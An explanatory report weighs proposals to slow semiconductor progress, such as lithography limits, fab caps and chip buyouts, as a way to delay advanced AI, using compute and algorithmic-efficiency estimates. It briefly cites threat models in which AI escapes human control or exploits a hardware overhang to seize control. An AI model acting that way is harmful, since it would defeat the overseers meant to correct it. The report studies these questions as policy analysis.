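# Slowing semiconductor progress as a way to delay advanced AI

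## What would slowing chip progress mean, and where does the idea come from?

Slowing semiconductor progress is a proposed way to delay advanced AI. The strongest AI systems need huge amounts of compute, the calculation that chips do to train and run them. If governments held back the whole chip industry, developers would have less compute and, on this argument, would need longer to build systems that could escape human control. Broad chip restraint, meaning any policy that slows the improvement or output of advanced chips in general, would affect much more than a rule about AI would, because the same factories supply phones, laptops and scientific computers.

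The idea predates the current AI boom, and its early advocates had somewhat different reasons for it. Their arguments depend on how chips improve.

### How chips get better

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds transistors, tiny electrical switches that do arithmetic when wired together. A modern processor has billions of them. Fitting more transistors into the same area lets each chip do more calculation, and for decades it also increased the amount of calculation each dollar bought (price-performance). In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady pace, and a decade later he put that pace at about every two years. This trend is called Moore's law. At that rate, the number of transistors grows 32-fold in a decade. Companies have kept the trend going by spending heavily on research, but no physical principle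 guarantees it.

Gains in the energy efficiency of computing have already slowed. *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips* (Burns 2024) cites estimates that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009, but only every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. That cuts the gain over a decade from 80-fold to 20-fold. One obstacle is heat. Transistors give it off as they work, and it escapes less easily when they are packed closer together.

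Chip manufacturing advances in generations called process nodes, each packing in more transistors than the last. Engineers name nodes by a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), though the names no longer match any particular feature on the chip.

Much of the difficulty in reaching a new node lies in lithography, which works a little like printing a photograph. A machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, chemicals etch the pattern in, and the process repeats for the next layer. Shorter wavelengths of light draw finer lines. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Chinese firms are trying to do without them by printing each layer in several passes on older equipment. According to the consultancy Deloitte, this seems to work, but much more slowly and at higher cost.

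All this happens in a factory called a fab, and a new one for advanced chips costs more than ten billion dollars. These fabs make AI accelerators, among other chips. Accelerators are designed to multiply and add many numbers at once, which is most of the arithmetic AI needs. They grew out of graphics processors for video games, and Nvidia is the leading designer.

### Why AI needs so much compute

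A modern AI model learns patterns from large amounts of text, images and code, then predicts the most useful response to a question, as Flynn (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds in a piece of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the guess, then repeats this with the next piece.

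Engineers estimate the cost of this with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of word-pieces in the training text)

The six is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter per word-piece, about two to make the guess and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. One Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so it would need about 95 years. A thousand of them would finish in five weeks.

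That is not a large training run by recent standards. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and they class both as only near the frontier. Besides training, developers also use chips to run experiments and serve their customers, as Feith (2026) told the same Senate committee.

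### Three ways to hold chips back

An AI developer's compute is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by each chip's computing power. Feith reports that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei, which also struggles to make its chips in quantity. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, therefore expects Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

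Governments could slow research on new process nodes by withdrawing subsidies, taxing the research or banning it. Each new chip would then perform about as well as the last, but the number of chips could keep growing, because existing fabs would still run and companies could build more of them. How well this works depends on how many technologies the restriction covers, because computing has moved to new kinds of hardware before. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote early and influential work on the risks of AI, pointed out in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law had continued through moves from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and to integrated circuits. He expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, but chips have kept improving long past that date. For this reason, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) suggests limiting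 advances in chip design and in unconventional machines such as photonic and quantum computers, as well as in lithography. Switching to a new technology would take time, though, since new ways of manufacturing semiconductors have historically needed decades to mature, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Limits on the sale of lithography machines can restrict their quality, their quantity or both. If ASML could not sell any machine better than its current models, chip features would soon stop shrinking, but fabs could still buy more of the current machines and make more chips. A cap on the number of machines would mainly limit output. The United States and the Netherlands already restrict who may buy EUV machines, chiefly to hold back China, whereas broad chip restraint would limit sales to every buyer.

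Limits on new fabs or total output restrict how many chips can be made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several such tools, including monitoring for the construction of new fabs, inspecting existing ones to check that they stay under a maximum number of chips, and shutting fabs down in ways that outsiders can confirm from satellite images or electricity use. Under a ban on new fabs, existing ones would keep producing at their usual rate, so the number of chips in use would still grow every year. The ban would also slow improvements in the chips themselves, since a new node usually needs a new or rebuilt fab. A simple cap on the number of chips would instead give chipmakers a strong reason to make each one as powerful as they could.

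Limiting the performance of each chip and limiting the number of chips made can have very different effects on how much compute is produced. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the performance of a new accelerator doubles every two years and the number made doubles every year. After five years, annual production of compute would have grown about 180-fold. It would still have grown 32-fold if the performance of each chip had been frozen, but less than sixfold if the number of chips had been frozen. Freezing the faster-growing factor reduces growth more, and in this example that factor is the number of chips. With different growth rates, freezing performance could have the larger effect.

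### The first proposals

Anthony Berglas, a software engineer, made an early case for stopping chip progress in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008). Berglas reasoned that a computer about as good at programming as people are could improve a copy of itself, that the copy could do the same, and that a machine much cleverer than its makers would probably destroy them. Berglas thought that nobody could stop software ideas from spreading, and that a small team anywhere might supply the last piece. But making powerful chips takes large investments, many kinds of specialist and extremely precise machinery, so Berglas proposed making it illegal to produce faster computers. The proposal was modelled on the control of nuclear fuel. Building a crude bomb is fairly easy for anyone who has plutonium, but governments control the plutonium.

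Ideally, Berglas wanted to go further by destroying existing processors and returning to machines like those of about 1990, with 10 megahertz processors and one megabyte of memory. He thought these were enough for nearly all useful applications. But the paper also states that hardware rarely limited AI progress at the time, and that the real obstacle was not knowing how to write the software. If so, a moratorium on faster chips would have restricted something that was not yet scarce, as a precaution for when somebody found the right program. Berglas later gave up the idea and no longer believed that restricting hardware could work.

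The fullest early treatment is *Slowing Moore's Law*, which the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in 2012 and has updated since. Branwen came across Berglas's proposal only after writing the essay, and credits it in a note. The essay starts from two hypothetical routes to machine intelligence. One is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the result as a program. The other is AI that programmers build from new algorithms. Emulation looked like straightforward engineering that would need enormous computing power. Branwen cites estimates from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, which supercomputers might reach anywhere between 2019 and 2111. AI from new algorithms might need just as much, or far less if someone found efficient methods that evolution had not produced.

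Slower chips would therefore make emulation less likely to arrive first, which was the purpose of the policy. Some people regarded emulated minds as untrustworthy and dangerous, and a government that shared their worry could regulate chip factories to make it more likely that AI from new algorithms came first. Holding back AI itself was at most a side effect. Branwen's essay is about whether chip progress could be slowed. Branwen did not defend the goal, saying that the case for it would have to be very solid and that the essay would not make it.

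Branwen thought a government could intervene in either chip research or the factories that make chips (fabs). If research stopped, manufacturers could still make existing production somewhat cheaper, but prices would soon level off. If research continued without fabs, the knowledge would be of little use, because chips made by hand would be few and very expensive.

Branwen argued that the persistence of Moore's law for more than half a century doesn't show it is unstoppable, because nobody had ever seriously tried to stop it. Governments had subsidised it, and the countries that mattered had enjoyed an unusually long peace, so its record is weak evidence of how it would fare under hostile regulation. This seems right, but it gives little reason to expect that an attempt to slow it would succeed.

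Another objection is that regulation would just scatter production among smaller factories. Branwen replied that fabs are huge because scale makes chips cheap, so scattering production would raise prices and slow progress, which is the regulator's goal. The essay relies on "Moore's second law", the claim that the cost of a fab doubles every three or four years. But its own figures, about $1.5 billion for a fab in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, imply a doubling roughly every seven years, which is still too fast for most companies to keep up with.

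In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether faster hardware is good at all. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises the reasoning. Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they are building. It could also create a hardware overhang, a surplus of chips that a new AI could exploit at once, leaving people less time to respond. Cheap computing also gives small projects a better chance, and Bostrom expected those to care less about safety.

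Bostrom also saw some points in favor of faster hardware. A faster transition makes it more likely that a single decision-maker ends up in charge, which he counted as a possible advantage, and earlier hardware had made the internet possible. But he thought existing computers were already good enough for most of what helps people communicate and deliberate. On balance, he judged faster hardware undesirable from an impersonal standpoint, which weighs how the whole future goes, whoever lives in it. From a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only what happens to people who already exist, faster hardware is probably desirable, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine, and advanced AI might supply it.

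Kenzi Amodei raised two objections in the same guide. The first is that people in the 1800s could also have said they had enough machines for the time being, and they would have been wrong. The second starts from the apparent absence of alien civilisations, which suggests that something usually stops a species before it spreads through space. An AI that seized control and expanded would be visible from afar, so the obstacle is probably something else, and waiting longer without AI may be riskier than Bostrom assumed. The first objection seems stronger, since the second depends on a lot of guesswork about aliens. Even if chip progress is regrettable, showing that a government should stop it would take much more argument.

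### What changed after 2012

Neither Berglas nor Branwen expected AI to be short of chips. Developers then found that neural networks, programs that learn from examples, kept improving as they grew and were trained on more data, so companies increased their spending. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI. The usual bottleneck in 2024 and 2025 was electricity for data centres, but in 2026 it is shifting to chip manufacturing.

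Today's AI comes from new algorithms, but it also needs the large amounts of hardware that Branwen associated with brain emulation. Slowing chip progress, which in his argument would help AI arrive before brain emulation, therefore now looks like a way to delay AI.

Recent proposals to limit chip progress have different aims. PauseAI's main demand is a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It treats limits on better chips as a longer-term measure, because it fears that a dangerous model might one day cost only a few thousand dollars to train, perhaps on consumer hardware. Its concern is chip quality, since counting chips will not help if ordinary ones become good enough. Burns also wants to limit how many transistors are packed into chips, but to save energy and open the industry to new companies, not to delay AI.

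In April 2026, the AI safety researcher David Krueger made the most drastic proposal, which is to get rid of all advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, under an international agreement that lets countries check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand over unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. An agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join.

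Krueger argues that if dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments will have to either watch what everyone does with a computer or accept that somebody will build it. They could avoid both by removing the specialised hardware that today's AI depends on. Krueger adds that consumers would give up little except AI, since phones and laptops have barely improved lately. That looks optimistic, because the most advanced fabs also make phone and laptop processors.

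Other advocates of a halt would let the chip industry keep operating. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would track new chips, ban training runs above 10^24 operations and prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements, reserves a halt in production for fabs that inspectors cannot track and, in the worst case, for all new chips. Krueger's plan does not require continuously judging what each chip is doing, but it does require finding existing chips, and he accepts that some would be missed. The longer governments wait, the more chips there will be to find and the more an overlooked batch could do.

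## How much of AI's progress comes from chips?

Developers have expanded AI compute mostly by buying more chips and running them longer. Better chips usually account for a fifth to a half of the growth, depending on the measure and the period.

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI considers scale the main reason that models have improved, although better algorithms also let developers get more out of the same chips.

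### Why training runs have grown

The compute in a training run depends on the number of chips, the speed of each one, how long the run lasts, and what share of their top speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI estimated how quickly these have grown for the largest models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 40% |
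| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 27% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the components multiply together, so a component that quadruples counts for twice as much as one that doubles. Developers also seem to get about 10 per cent closer to their chips' top speed each year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, and the true gain could be zero.

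Training runs can't keep getting longer, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats one year as the practical maximum. Once developers reach it, training compute can grow only as fast as the hardware does, about 2.4-fold a year. Faster chips would then account for about 40 per cent of this slower growth, so freezing chip speed would matter more than its past share suggests.

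Measuring spending instead of chips gives a similar result. The cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year while their compute rises fivefold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute as it did the year before. On these figures, higher spending explains nearly four-fifths of the growth in compute.

### More chips or better ones?

Training is only one use of AI chips, so total sales matter too. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100, the rate was about sixfold. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

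That average hides a big difference between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $39 billion of spending on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. In 2024 spending tripled while a dollar bought 23 per cent more performance, so extra spending produced about 85 per cent of the growth in compute. In 2025 spending rose by 63 per cent and a dollar bought 91 per cent more performance, so better value for money produced more than half of the growth. Over the two years, about two-thirds of the growth came from spending.

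The growth in compute in 2024 needed hardly any technical progress. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024 (the H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory). If governments had frozen the performance of each chip at the end of 2023, they would have slowed the next year's growth only slightly, while freezing the number of chips would have stopped most of it.

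Price-performance also depends on profit margins. The TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own use, offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays little more than the manufacturing cost, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia a large margin. If chips stopped improving, competition could still lower the prices of existing ones, as long as the policy didn't also make them scarce.

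Better chips account for a larger share of growth when it is measured by hardware rather than by spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in leading systems the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, an even split. However, the dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and counting chips ignores the growing amount of silicon in each one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about AI's near future, measures silicon area instead. It projects that the area of AI chips produced will grow about eightfold over four years and their computing power 30-fold, so more silicon explains about 60 per cent of the growth and better silicon about 40 per cent.

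### What could improve without better lithography?

Smaller transistors are only one reason that chips get faster. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, breaks down a 5,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2024 in how fast a single Nvidia chip could run AI models. The largest part, about 32-fold, came from representing each number with as few as four bits (binary digits) instead of 32. Another 12.5-fold came from instructions that multiply whole grids of numbers at once, instead of one pair at a time. New process nodes contributed only about threefold. Skipping calculations that involve zeros doubled the speed, and so did putting more silicon in each chip.

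At face value, new nodes supplied about 13 per cent of the improvement, and performance would have risen by 85 per cent a year without them. But projecting that rate forward would be a mistake, because the two biggest gains are largely used up. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room to shrink number formats further.

Improving the instructions further would also save little energy. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the energy of one simple multiplication and addition. But a grid instruction does so much arithmetic that this overhead adds only 16 to 22 per cent. Dally still expected about another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, skipped zeros and better data movement, but did not say when.

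Dally's breakdown probably also understates how much smaller transistors contributed, because the circuits that multiply grids of numbers take up space, and far fewer of them would have fit on a chip in 2012.

Comparing chips at the same precision gives a more realistic rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that performance on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years (about 62 per cent growth a year). They argue that "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of Nvidia's progress, gives nearly double the true rate because it compares older chips on long numbers with newer chips on short ones. Excluding number formats and skipped zeros from Dally's list leaves a 75-fold gain over 12 years, or 43 per cent a year. New nodes account for a quarter of that gain.

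Nvidia's Blackwell chips show what designers can do without a new node. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, produces both the H100 and Blackwell on versions of the same process, Epoch AI notes. Yet Blackwell was the main reason price-performance jumped 91 per cent in 2025. Dally puts the H100 at 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the Blackwell B200 at 10,000 trillion. But the B200 joins two dies, or pieces of silicon, where the H100 has one, so each die is only about 25 per cent faster. A freeze on process nodes would therefore not have stopped Blackwell, but a cap on silicon wafers would have removed most of its advantage.

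Memory matters as much as arithmetic when a chip runs a model, because the chip must read the model's parameters to produce each new word-piece. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, this reading takes about 2.8 of the 3.85 milliseconds needed per word-piece, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design. Newer manufacturing processes do little to speed this up. Between a 45-nanometre process and a much newer one, the energy used for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, but the energy used to send a signal along a wire fell by less than half. The energy used to reach external memory over a conventional connection didn't fall at all.

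Memory improved mainly through packaging, which means joining separate pieces of silicon into one unit. High-bandwidth memory, for example, is made of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and speed of the memory attached to Nvidia's chips doubled only about every 3.3 years, less than half as fast as arithmetic performance.

Designers can also make the connections between chips faster, so that dozens of chips work almost like a single chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which probably explains the difference.

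Packages are also still getting larger. TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area, according to 张's report on the company's October earnings call (*台积电法说会*, 2026).

If lithography stopped improving, a rough guess is that chips would still improve by 10 to 30 per cent a year at fixed precision, compared with about 60 per cent recently. The low end is Blackwell's gain per die, spread over two years. The high end is the contribution of better instructions and extra silicon in Dally's account. Neither figure is a forecast, and gains from memory and networking would be additional.

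A ban on better lithography machines would also take years to have much effect. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt High-NA, the next kind of EUV machine, until 2030, and it expects to mass-produce chips on its 1.4-nanometre process in 2028. To stop that improvement, governments would have to restrict the new process itself.

### Which parts are in short supply?

Chip production is now a tighter limit than electricity, but some parts of an AI chip have been scarcer than others. Each chip needs processor dies cut from a silicon wafer, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them.

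Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the main bottleneck, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. High-bandwidth memory takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, CNAS reports, and each new generation of AI chips uses more of it.

CNAS also counts processor wafers among the tightest constraints. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 and have run near or above 100 per cent since late that year. Customers have booked all of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. TSMC can't add capacity quickly, because a new fab takes two to four years to build. Part of the shortage arose because TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024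 than in 2022.

In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive suggested that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether its customers would have enough money and electricity to use the chips.

The effect of a limit on new fabs would depend partly on how much existing capacity AI chips could take over. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 per cent a year, but production of AI chips could grow much faster because their designers outbid phone makers and other customers for existing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of the world's advanced processor dies in 2025. With enough memory and packaging, they could in principle have increased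 production about eightfold without any new fabs.

AI was already using over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so a limit on either would have held it back almost at once. As AI takes a larger share of processor wafers, a ban on new fabs would also affect it sooner.

### Why energy per calculation matters

Power is still the main constraint for some companies. Microsoft was naming energy as its primary concern in late 2025, according to CNAS. When a data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, its compute depends on how much energy each calculation takes:

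calculations per second = power supply ÷ energy per calculation

AI 2027 forecasts that the data centre power needed for computing capacity equal to one H100 will fall from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55 kilowatts over four years. A one-gigawatt data centre could then hold the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s instead of about 770,000. Without the efficiency gain, its owner would need about 2.4 gigawatts to get the same compute, and gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

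Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40 per cent a year, although its stated doubling time of 2.7 years implies only 29 per cent. Either way, companies have increased their power supply faster. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year, Epoch AI estimates. Efficiency gains therefore accounted for about a fifth of OpenAI's compute growth.

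A freeze on chip quality would hurt developers most where electricity is scarce, because they could not make up for less efficient chips by installing more of them. A cap on the number of chips would instead leave some electricity unused, and developers would have less reason to retire older, less efficient chips.

### Compute for experiments and for customers

AI developers can move chips between training, experiments and serving customers. CNAS lists the choices a shortage forces on them: limit customers' use, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Anthropic, for instance, has tightened the limits on its Claude models at busy times. A developer that prioritized research could continue its experiments and training runs for a while by serving fewer customers, but it would lose revenue it needs to buy more chips.

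Leading developers can also increase their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Other organisations still use much of the total, so if new chips were capped, the best-funded developers could keep adding compute, at least at first, by renting some of that capacity.

Older chips would also reduce the effect of a freeze. Among Nvidia's AI chips from the V100 onward, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Faster chips then replace the older ones in the largest training runs, though the older ones remain useful for other work. If new chips were no better than old ones, the old ones would stay competitive until they wore out, and almost every chip the fabs made would add to the compute available for frontier training.

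## Would better algorithms make up for slower chips?

Better algorithms would probably make up for only some of the lost compute. Algorithms have improved quickly for more than a decade, and developers short of chips would try harder to improve them. But much of the measured improvement appeared only as developers trained larger models, and researchers need chips to test new ideas. Slowing the growth of compute would therefore probably slow algorithms too, though nobody knows by how much.

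### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches last year's score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The developer's effective compute has also tripled, because the same chips now do the work of three times as many. Researchers can't observe this gain directly, so they collect the training compute, release date and performance of many models, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods. That remainder also includes gains from better training data, so it isn't strictly algorithmic.

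Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then fitted a simple equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires a group of models that differ in size but not in method, and the researchers had enough data for only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match one year of that gain with compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) times as much, or about six times, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold a year.

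Small errors in k change this result a lot because k is in an exponent. Taken separately, the three groups of models gave rates of about 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold, and the confidence intervals ranged from no improvement to 50-fold.

The best-known earlier estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which measured progress by models' errors in predicting text rather than by their test scores. It found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year, for a total gain of 22,000-fold over roughly a decade. The calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers choose how much compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the developers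 with the best methods also train the largest models, the data can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho has since called this criticism potentially devastating and accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Newer estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed to isolate the algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured the length of tasks that models can complete, but relied on just two groups of models to estimate the effect of compute. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho gives a personal best guess for all stages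 of training.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms alone | 1.6-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text | about 3-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
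| MIRI | Matching an earlier model | 60-fold |

MIRI's figure tracks how much less compute later developers need to match an existing capability. They often catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation spreads existing abilities but doesn't create new ones, because somebody has to train the larger model first. Even as a measure of catching up, 60-fold may be too high. One reader who commented on MIRI's essay called it an overestimate but thought threefold too low. The rate of catching up affects how long a limit can keep existing abilities away from small groups, but the slower rate at the frontier matters more for delaying more advanced AI.

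In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure combines better hardware, better software and changes in what companies charge. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the effect of software by looking only at open models, which many companies can compete to offer, and adjusting for falling hardware prices. It found an improvement of about threefold a year. But according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, even that figure reflects the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because of distillation, rather than the cost of training one.

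### The case that algorithms would fill the gap

Ideas are much harder to control than chip factories, as Berglas argued. Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. Scarce computing power would also give developers more reason to improve their algorithms. Chinese developers working under US export controls have had to use compute sparingly, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3, the next best open model, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

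How much faster algorithms would have to improve depends on what the policy freezes. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so offsetting a loss in one takes a proportional gain in the other. Suppose efficiency triples each year. In the largest training runs, faster chips have multiplied compute by about 1.4 a year and more chips by about 1.7. To offset a freeze on chip speed, efficiency would have to improve 4.2-fold a year. To offset a freeze on the number of chips in each run, it would have to improve about fivefold a year. If training compute stopped growing, after growing fivefold a year, efficiency would have to improve 15-fold a year.

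An algorithmic improvement of 4.2-fold a year is well within the range of current estimates, so a freeze on chip speed alone might have little effect. An improvement of fifteenfold a year would mean that doublings came about two and a half times as often as before.

According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a 2013 review by Katja Grace covered several decades of progress in other fields, such as chess, Go and physics simulation, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, since people notice and measure the problems that are improving fastest. The figures also come from decades when computers kept getting faster, so they are weak evidence about what algorithms can do when hardware stops improving.

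### Do the gains depend on scale?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain by reproducing it. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold reduction predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements the team didn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold.

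Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gave a 352-fold advantage. Developers had also learned to balance model size against the amount of training text, which multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of this total, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law.

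If this is right, steady yearly gains did not require new discoveries every year. Developers adopted the transformer after 2017, then got more out of it each time they trained a larger model. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the transformer's advantage would have stayed at about 77-fold, the estimate for that year's compute.

Past rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to what would happen under a freeze, because they depend on the baseline used. A series of increasingly large modern models improves in efficiency by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer. Developers facing a freeze would already be using transformers, so they would need improvements on those.

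Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until more compute arrives. In the meantime, the unused ideas would pile up as a software overhang.

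But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A lasting limit on compute would give them more reason to look for methods that suit smaller training runs. There is some evidence that such methods exist. The same paper reports that algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

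The experiments also have weaknesses. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute. LSTMs might do better if engineers spent as many years tuning them as they have transformers. If the estimated difference in how the designs scale is off by 25 per cent, the two scale-dependent changes still explain most of the gain, but the total gain could change considerably. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which other researchers estimate is equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute.

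Better data could be a way around the limit. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers had mainly improved their training data, although newer algorithms have begun to contribute more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested datasets and model designs from 2019 against those from about 2025 and found that the datasets mattered more. Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay that models had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and thinks data explains this better than scale does.

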